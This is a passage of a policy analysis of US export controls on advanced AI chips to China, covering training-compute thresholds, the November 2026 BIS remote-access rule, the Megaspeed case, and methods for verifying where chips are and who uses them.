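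Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo dismissed such quantities, replying that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. He has a point about training the largest models, but an army doesn't need to train one. McFaul and Bresnick report that a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s in May 2025 to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using two existing models that it called DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Sixteen H100s would need about 67 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but they could fine-tune Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a billion tokens in about 11 hours.

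McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents can't establish how many American chips the PLA uses. Many of the requests require domestic technology. The procurement evidence shows what military buyers want and which models they think are useful, but it is weak evidence of what they have fielded and can't establish how much computing power they have in total.

### Where the leading Chinese models fall

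The models named in these requests took less computing power to train than the thresholds, so even a perfectly enforced duty to report runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered none of them. DeepSeek-V3 took a third of the European threshold, and its successor R1 added comparatively little. DeepSeek-70B is presumably a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek retrained on R1's answers. By the 6 × P × D formula, Llama 3.3 itself took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Qwen-32B took between 3 and 7 × 10²⁴, depending on which version the laboratory meant.

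The same formula gives estimates for several leading Chinese models of 2025 and 2026, using the figures that their developers published for the first long training run:

| Model | Release | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
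| Zhipu's GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | undisclosed | 36 trillion | 0.7–2 × 10²⁵ | Uncertain |
| Zhipu's GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Probably not |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Borderline |

Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters, but Alibaba hasn't disclosed how many it uses for each token. If it uses more than 46 billion, its training took over 10²⁵ operations. The range in the table assumes that it uses between 3% of its parameters, as Kimi K2 does, and 9%, as Qwen3-235B does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would exceed 10²⁵ operations if its later training stages added about 6% to the total, which is quite likely.

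None of these models comes close to the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, while the European threshold would cover one or two. Developers of closed models often publish too little for this calculation, and larger Chinese runs may have happened since the spring of 2026. Training runs are growing. DeepSeek used nearly three times as much compute for V4-Pro as it had for V3 about 16 months earlier.

### How a military system stays below the threshold

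The simplest way to build military AI is to adapt a model that somebody else trained for civilian use. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers built on one of Meta's Llama models for military communication and gathering intelligence from public sources. Reuters reported in 2024 that some of the researchers worked at institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The team started with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama and trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record held 500 tokens and the team trained the model on each one three times, the adaptation took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take a server with eight H100s less than an hour and a half.

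Meta's Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research, doubted that so little data could achieve much. She may well have been right about ChatBIT, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone in the PLA had deployed it. But the method's usefulness doesn't depend on ChatBIT's quality. The American company Scale AI adapted a Llama model in the same way to answer defence questions. Whoever adapts an open model gets the ability its developer paid for and needs only a tiny training run of their own.

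Developers also keep reducing the compute needed for the same performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by late 2026. DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with the estimate. Training it took about a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4, and it matched GPT-4o, GPT-4's stronger successor, on many of the tests for which DeepSeek published results.

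Part of that saving may depend on compute used by other developers. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories reportedly trained on the outputs of American models, a form of distillation. The compute used to produce those outputs is counted in another developer's total, if it is counted at all.

An army can also use its computing power for inference. IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 give better answers when they use more computation to reason about a problem. A planning staff could have a modest model generate hundreds of plans and keep the best, or run it continuously on intercepted messages. In a year of such work, 2,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the European threshold. This would not trigger a report, because none of the computation was used for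 training.

### Whether compute measures danger

Critics of compute thresholds question the link between compute and danger. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that this link is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models can beat much larger ones, and developers can raise performance after training in ways that the FLOP count does not measure. Chatham House also argues that gains in efficiency have weakened any policy built around hardware.

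Military uses strengthen this criticism. A flight controller trained for under a minute can steer a weapon, while a chatbot that took a million times as much compute as an object detector may be harmless. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would usefully cover nearly all the models in the table of Chinese developers, but to cover an object detector like YOLOv5x, officials would have to lower it to 2 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 reaches in less than a day. They would then receive reports from students and shops, and would struggle to pick out the military projects, if anyone reported those at all.

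Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend it as an initial filter for choosing which models to inspect more closely, and say that governments shouldn't use it alone to decide what a developer must do. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a similar case for chips that can prove how their owners used them. They expect that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think that a system of such chips could govern the most powerful models, which they consider likely to be the greatest source of international security risk.

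The filter argument works for general-purpose models. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models, and that the PLA then adopts them. If so, officials who know what the laboratories are training would have early warning of what military units could be using a year later, including for cyber operations. The reporting threshold would have to be low enough to include the leading Chinese models, and 10²⁶ is currently too high.

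The usefulness of a report also depends on whether the developer intends to release the model. Once DeepSeek publishes a model, American officials can download and test it, so they learn little from a report of its training compute. They would learn much more from reports on unreleased models or on runs still under way. But they would learn only that a laboratory in Hangzhou was training something large, and perhaps what it could do. To find out whether a PLA unit had a copy, they would need other evidence, such as the procurement notices that led researchers to DeepSeek.

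## Renting chips abroad: the remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in Malaysia. BIS had long advised that selling computing power was not an export because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale).

The rental business grew as the United States tightened its controls on sales. National Law Review reports that demand for advanced chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers. Import figures don't show how much of the imported chips' computing power Chinese companies used, because the data centres also serve local and American customers and the rental contracts are private.

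The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives, to train AI models on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. That November it reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, where the Shanghai developer INF Tech was to use them. Nvidia couldn't sell such chips to China. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia.

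### The Megaspeed case

The best-known company in this business is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. Singapore's police were also investigating. Megaspeed said it obeyed the law, and Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips.

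The case involves two suspicions. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been smuggling. Keeping them in Malaysia or Indonesia and renting them to Chinese customers seemed legal at the time, and many other providers did it.

In November 2026, The Vanguard USA relayed a TechCrunch report that linked Megaspeed to an alleged Chinese spy and said the US government reportedly wanted to blacklist the company. These are third-hand allegations, and no court or agency appears to have published a finding that Megaspeed broke the export rules.

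### The limit of 12 million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, while BIS was still inviting comments. It added section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP scores. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

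National Law Review calculates that it would take at least 758 H100s or H200s to exceed the limit, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, with 72 Blackwell chips in each, would also exceed it. Those 95 servers would draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS had earlier told exporters to look closely. If the servers in the Malaysian deal held eight H100s each, that deal was about three times the limit. Indosat's chips would be about seven times the limit if they were all for INF Tech.

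To compare the limit with the reporting thresholds, it has to be converted from a speed into a total. At 40% utilisation, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the chips would perform:

758 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a billion tokens | 2 × 10²⁰ | 11 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
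| European reporting threshold | 10²⁵ | just over a year |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Threshold in California and New York | 10²⁶ | over 10 years |

The limit therefore applies to customers who are far from having to report anything. It is also about 1/130 of the cluster size that owners had to report under Executive Order 14110, measured at 16 bits. But a Chinese laboratory could still rent enough computing power to train another DeepSeek-V3 without its provider needing a licence under this section. With 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast for the same TPP, the times in the table could fall by up to half.

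Because the limit is on capacity, the length of the rental doesn't seem to matter. A customer that rents 3,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, though it could perform only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year could perform twelve times as much and stay below the limit. But the limit also covers running models, which the reporting laws mostly leave out.

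### Whose computing power counts

BIS adds up the access that all covered companies get from a data centre, according to WilmerHale. If a Malaysian data centre rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another, the total is about 12.7 million TPP, and its supplier needs a licence for the next delivery. Read literally, section 744.24 requires this licence even if the new chips are for a Malaysian bank, because the requirement depends on what the data centre provides and to whom.

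Providers can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, including through digital links. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from their other capacity.

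A Chinese customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies, each of which would see only a customer below the limit. This would be a poor way to train one large model, since the chips would have to exchange results over slow links, but it would work well for separate experiments or for generating synthetic data.

A smaller data centre can still exceed BIS's separate 50% limit on renting to a single Chinese company. If it has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one such company, the rented chips total less than 12 million TPP but exceed the 50% limit.

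The licence requirement can also apply when a customer from outside China trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in the training or provides the company with models, according to a BIS explanation quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule the same way. This closes an obvious way around the controls, in which a Singapore company rents the chips and gives the trained model to a Chinese company. But "providing" models could also cover a Thai start-up that sells a customer-service chatbot to a Chinese retailer.

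Chip suppliers are supposed to discover this through the data centre's know-your-customer checks. They must obtain information about those checks, including whether anyone based in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, and be able to show it to BIS. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a data centre doesn't answer, that counts against the supplier, which must resolve the doubt before shipping.

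These checks give suppliers a strong reason to ask questions, but they depend on what the data centre's customers disclose. A Chinese company that hides behind a nominee owner in Singapore might pass them. A supplier in California can also do little to check who logs in to a server in Johor after delivering the chips.

### Chips already abroad

The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country. Whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, then needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original import. The National Law Review adds that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

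A foreign server maker that uses American chips also can't rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content if it knows that its servers will be used for rentals above the limit.

Data centres that were already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Any that don't have one by then, even if they have applied, "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't explained what will happen to a data centre that applies on time and is still waiting for an answer. BIS also hasn't explained what it will consider when reviewing applications.

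The threat could work even if few data centres receive a penalty. A cloud provider that can't buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will soon struggle to compete, so it may drop a Chinese customer rather than risk losing its supply. Providers that plan to run their existing chips for years, or to replace them with Chinese ones, have less to fear.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The rule exempts computing power provided only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses the next video in a feed or suggests products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and must not generate new content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

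BIS says it exempts these systems because they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose apps constantly make recommendations to customers outside China.

It is also the only part of section 744.24 that depends on what the chips compute, which makes it the hardest part to check. The same chips could rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight. A provider can't tell which they are doing from the customer's name or the number of chips, so it would have to inspect the software, monitor how the chips are used or trust the customer. The word "exclusively" is also a problem for honest companies, because the same app may recommend a product and write the advertisement for it.

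### New licence destinations and monthly reports

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to almost any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes this as a response to concerns about chips being diverted to China. BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators, and the commerce secretary can add countries to the list. The US government also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and less favourable treatment under its export controls.

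Malaysia seems to have been preparing for more scrutiny. Days before the rule came out, its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Buyers based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the licence requirement for these five countries if the supplier files the monthly reports that section 743.10 requires. The supplier must name the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and any other end users, and give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports will give BIS a fairly detailed list of the chips that American companies bring into Southeast Asia, but they won't cover what anyone trains on those chips.

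An American cloud company in Malaysia still has to comply with section 744.24. It can import 10,000 H100s without a licence under the rule for the five countries, but it needs one if it plans to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company. It could rent the same company 800 H100s in Virginia without a licence. National Law Review explains that section 744.24 covers only foreign data centres, because chips installed in the United States have never been exported.

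The United Arab Emirates gets easier treatment. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reported in July that the Commerce Department had opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence. Under the November rule, most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE need a licence, but BIS presumes approval. No licence is needed if the buyer and every end user are on a pre-approved list. Holland & Knight calls the licence requirement new, while Legal 500 says the rule preserves the treatment adopted in July. Legal 500 adds that pre-approved companies must still comply with the data-centre limit, so an Emirati provider can't use its status to rent freely to Chinese customers.

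BIS used the same rule to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The new limit is less than half of what the old rule's small-order exception allowed each recipient per year, though it measures the access Chinese companies have at any one time rather than yearly shipments. The control on model weights is also gone, so a Chinese laboratory that legally trains a model on rented chips doesn't face that control when it takes the model home.

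The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs made abroad. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled, and BIS has removed two ways of overcoming that presumption for designers with ties to listed countries. The rule also affects Israeli companies. Holland & Knight warns that they can't qualify as "authorized" designers and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

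### A limit on capacity, whatever the purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies section 744.24 as an end-use control, but the use it controls is renting out a large amount of computing power to a company from a country the rule covers. BIS justifies the rule by citing military and intelligence dangers, including nuclear and other mass-casualty weapons, better conventional weapons and cyber-espionage, but the licence requirement doesn't depend on any of them. Renting 800 H100s to a Chinese hospital group that studies scans would trigger this requirement, while renting 50 to a front company for the Chinese army would not.

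The front company's provider could still break the older military rules, but only if it knew something about the military purpose. The new limit has the advantages and disadvantages of a performance threshold, and it does not cover most of the small training runs that military units seem to need.

The rule makes more sense as a control on China's large commercial laboratories, whose models the army can adopt later. Those laboratories need thousands of chips, and someone will now have to apply for a licence for each large rental abroad. BIS could grant the licence on condition that the provider reports the customer's training runs, just as the H200 rule in the Federal Register made sales conditional on checks against unauthorised remote users. Section 744.24 does not require this condition, and BIS could also refuse the licence or approve it without asking about training.

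### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS may not have had the authority to do all of this. The Export Control Reform Act gives it power over exports, reexports and transfers of items, and BIS had advised for years that selling computing power was none of these. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale observes that BIS's support for the bill suggests it thought it needed a new law.

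BIS's authority is strongest when it restricts new shipments. It has long required licences based on what a buyer will do with a chip, and renting the chip to a Chinese company can count as such a use. Its authority is weaker when a foreign data centre changes how it uses chips it already owns, although the EAR's definition of a transfer supports BIS's position. Its authority seems weakest for the 90-day deadline, because a data centre that continues an existing rental ships nothing and changes nothing. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that would make continuing illegal. That may be why BIS threatens such data centres with losing future supplies.

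The US government also seems to have disagreed internally about the rule. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually announce that others wrote their regulations, and WilmerHale takes the wording as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule.

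Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked data centres to be important issues, and WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low". Holland & Knight warns of a significant compliance burden for everyone from chip designers to cloud providers. Some of that burden is intended, since BIS wants suppliers to investigate customers they could previously ignore. The complaint is stronger where companies can't tell what would satisfy BIS, as with the recommender exemption.

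BIS's most disputed claim is that its 50% test has applied since 2023. National Law Review mocks the idea that companies had been subject to this control for years without seeing it, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS's May 2025 policy statement on AI training also casts doubt on the claim, because it would have been strange to emphasise military-intelligence and weapons uses if many of the largest rentals were already illegal whatever their purpose. If BIS tries to punish a provider for a rental from 2024, it will have to explain why it waited until November 2026 to spell out the 50% test.

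## Checking where chips are and what they compute

To enforce any of these rules, a regulator needs to know where a chip is, who is using it and what it is computing. An H100 can be at its licensed location in Johor while a laboratory in Shenzhen rents it. Even if the laboratory gives its real name, it can train something other than what it declared. Of the three, location is the easiest to check from outside and what the chip is computing is the hardest.

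Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or outside auditors could have working within about a year:

| Question | Method | Intrusion on the chip's owner | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Export documents | Little | Low |
| | On-site inspection | Heavy | High |
| | Inspection by fixed video camera | Moderate, mostly during set-up | Medium |
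| | Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Moderate | Medium |
| | Random return requests | Moderate | High |
| | Signal delay | Little | High |
| Who is using it? | Enhanced KYC checks | Little | Medium |
| | Audits of those checks | Little | Medium |
| For what? | Comparing declared use with line of business | Little | Low |
| | Auditing each customer's computing | Moderate | Medium |

A method is rated high if even a well-resourced buyer with state backing would find it hard to evade, medium if a sophisticated buyer could get around it, and low if a moderately resourced buyer could defeat it alone. The ratings are based on the authors' judgement rather than tests. Two of the three methods rated high, return requests and signal delay, have never been used in export enforcement.

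### Documents, inspections and return requests

In a document check, an auditor picks a random sample of exported chips, follows each one through the export licence, invoice, shipping papers, carrier's tracking data and warehouse receipt, and lists the shipments whose papers don't match. This is cheap, and software could do much of the reading, but people forge papers, and the trail is hard to follow once a foreign reseller owns the chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think the method is mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

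Before an on-site inspection, the data centre sends its licence, floor plan and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors then compare a random sample of the chips with the list, take photographs and report any discrepancies. They need a reliable list, but BIS often doesn't have one. Its records show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many should be in the building today. Its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centres in a pre-approval programme have to keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

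An inspector doesn't need to check every chip. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and the inspector looks for n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 30 chosen at random has a 96% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only one in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspector would have to look for about 300 to raise it to 95%. A short visit can therefore expose large-scale diversion but could easily miss small-scale diversion.

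The formula works only if the inspector can recognise a genuine chip. In 2026, federal prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men staged non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that the equipment works and that their hosts are who they claim to be. They can also verify a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically, which is much better evidence than a label. On-site inspection deserves its high rating only if inspectors make these checks.

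Auditors could inspect data centres by video, which is cheaper than travelling to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and a data centre could install similar ones. Alternatively, an employee could carry a camera through the building while a remote auditor says where to go. The obvious danger is that the video could be AI-generated. Auditors can reduce this risk by making unpredictable requests and by adding other sensors, such as laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment.

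With random return requests, BIS would choose a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip that arrives on time was very probably in the country when the request went out. Staff would examine it and send it back. Data centres already remove faulty chips, and a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. Returning chips would be more burdensome for newer systems that mount several processors on one board.

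BIS would first need a central register of chip owners, and the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a substitute. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signal-delay check uses the fact that no message travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds and sends it back, and the server measures the time between sending and receiving. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy:

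d ≤ ½ × v × t

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of round-trip delay adds at most 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster, so a cautious checker would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond.

| Round trip | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in air |
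|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out all of mainland China, even on the cautious assumption. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres away, and a chip there could reply in as little as 3 milliseconds.

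A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign the message. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from southern China or from a data centre that really is in Malaysia but has a poor connection. The checker therefore needs landmarks close to the chips, particularly near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule out China by itself only if the reply arrived within roughly a millisecond.

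Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for developing the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for running a network of landmarks. Even $12.5 million a year is under 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and chipmakers could pay it themselves.

The check works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. Someone who controls the network or a landmark could also falsify the timing, which is another reason to use many landmarks and compare their results with a register. A smuggled chip may stop responding, which gives officials a reason to investigate but doesn't show where the chip went or stop it from working.

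### What Nvidia has released

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that data-centre owners could install to monitor their chips. The company stressed that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, a sensitive subject in China. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that the software could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. According to PC Guide, this estimate is said to be about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address, which often gives the wrong town but usually the right country. It could therefore normally show whether a chip was in Malaysia or China.

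Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence product generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The owner installs a small program on each server, which sends Nvidia data on power, temperature, utilisation and faults. The program can read this data but can't change the chip's settings. Once a day, or on request, the chip also signs a description of its configuration, which Nvidia uses to check that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software.

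Nvidia offers this signed check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although the monitoring also works on the older Hopper generation. Much of the argument over China is about the H100 and H200, which are both Hopper chips. The hardware may not be the obstacle, since Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype of delay-based checks worked on the H100.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Customers will be able to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue visiting sites after delivery. The software covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide, though that count includes other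 companies' products.

The requirement applies to one kind of customer. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A shell company that passes its chips on before installing them would probably never run the software, so Nvidia would have to notice that those chips had never appeared.

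### The Chip Security Act after the November elections

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, and make chipmakers report credible information that chips have been diverted. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorsed exploring location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

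The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

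The Act's prospects improved in November. Democrats won the House, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job for 11 days after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. The Senate had already put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker on 3 January, promised to work to keep such provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

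On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

How much the Act would achieve depends on what the Commerce Department accepts as verification. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on the same interview with Foster, reports that the draft allows site inspections, sworn statements by companies or location signals from the chips. A sworn statement adds little when the company is dishonest. Location signals are harder to evade, and a CSET study in September found that they are also the cheapest option.

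None of these would let officials switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

### Smuggled chips and hidden data centres

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because analysts have to rely on court cases, press investigations and sellers' own claims. The Financial Times found that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. The office of Republican senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

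Nvidia disputes the scale of chip diversion. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. By October 2026, the company was calling the diverted quantity insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, Infobae reports. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg has since reported finding Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. The discovery shows that some of the most restricted chips reached China, though it doesn't settle how many.

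BIS has few people to check where chips are. Its budget was about $191 million in both 2024 and 2025, and in recent years it has had roughly 500 to 600 employees, who also handle all other dual-use exports. For years it reportedly had a single export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Australia. Avellar and Grunewald also blame outdated technology, and they don't think the requested $450 million would be enough. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, but no such system exists yet. An auditor who depends on exporters for business may be reluctant to fail them, so BIS would have to check the auditors' work.

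Informants may be a cheaper source of leads. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information and require BIS to investigate credible reports within 60 days. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed House approval.

Most of these methods start with declared chips, and nuclear inspections once worked in a similar way. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency now considers a much wider range of information about a country, and Avellar and Grunewald want export enforcement to do the same.

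For data centres, that information includes satellite images, power use and company records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 30% of peak speed, that many H100s would reach the European reporting threshold in 39 days. Epoch AI used business records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips it counted to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total.

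### Checking who the user is

A chip that has never left Malaysia passes every location check, even if a Chinese company rents it. KYC checks are supposed to identify that company. In the enhanced version that Avellar and Grunewald propose for high-risk sales, the seller collects the customer's registration details, ultimate owners, directors, intended use and data-centre addresses. It then screens the names against the Entity List, the Military End-User List and several other US lists, and uses commercial software to search for hidden links between companies. Finally, it sends BIS a signed form in which it states that it found no red flags or explains how it resolved them.

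These checks cost relatively little and can stop a sale before the chips ship. But they are only as reliable as the company records they use, and a carefully concealed owner may not appear in any database. They also cover the customer only as of the day of the sale. A cloud provider can repeat them whenever it takes on a new user, whereas a chip exporter usually has no reason to check again.

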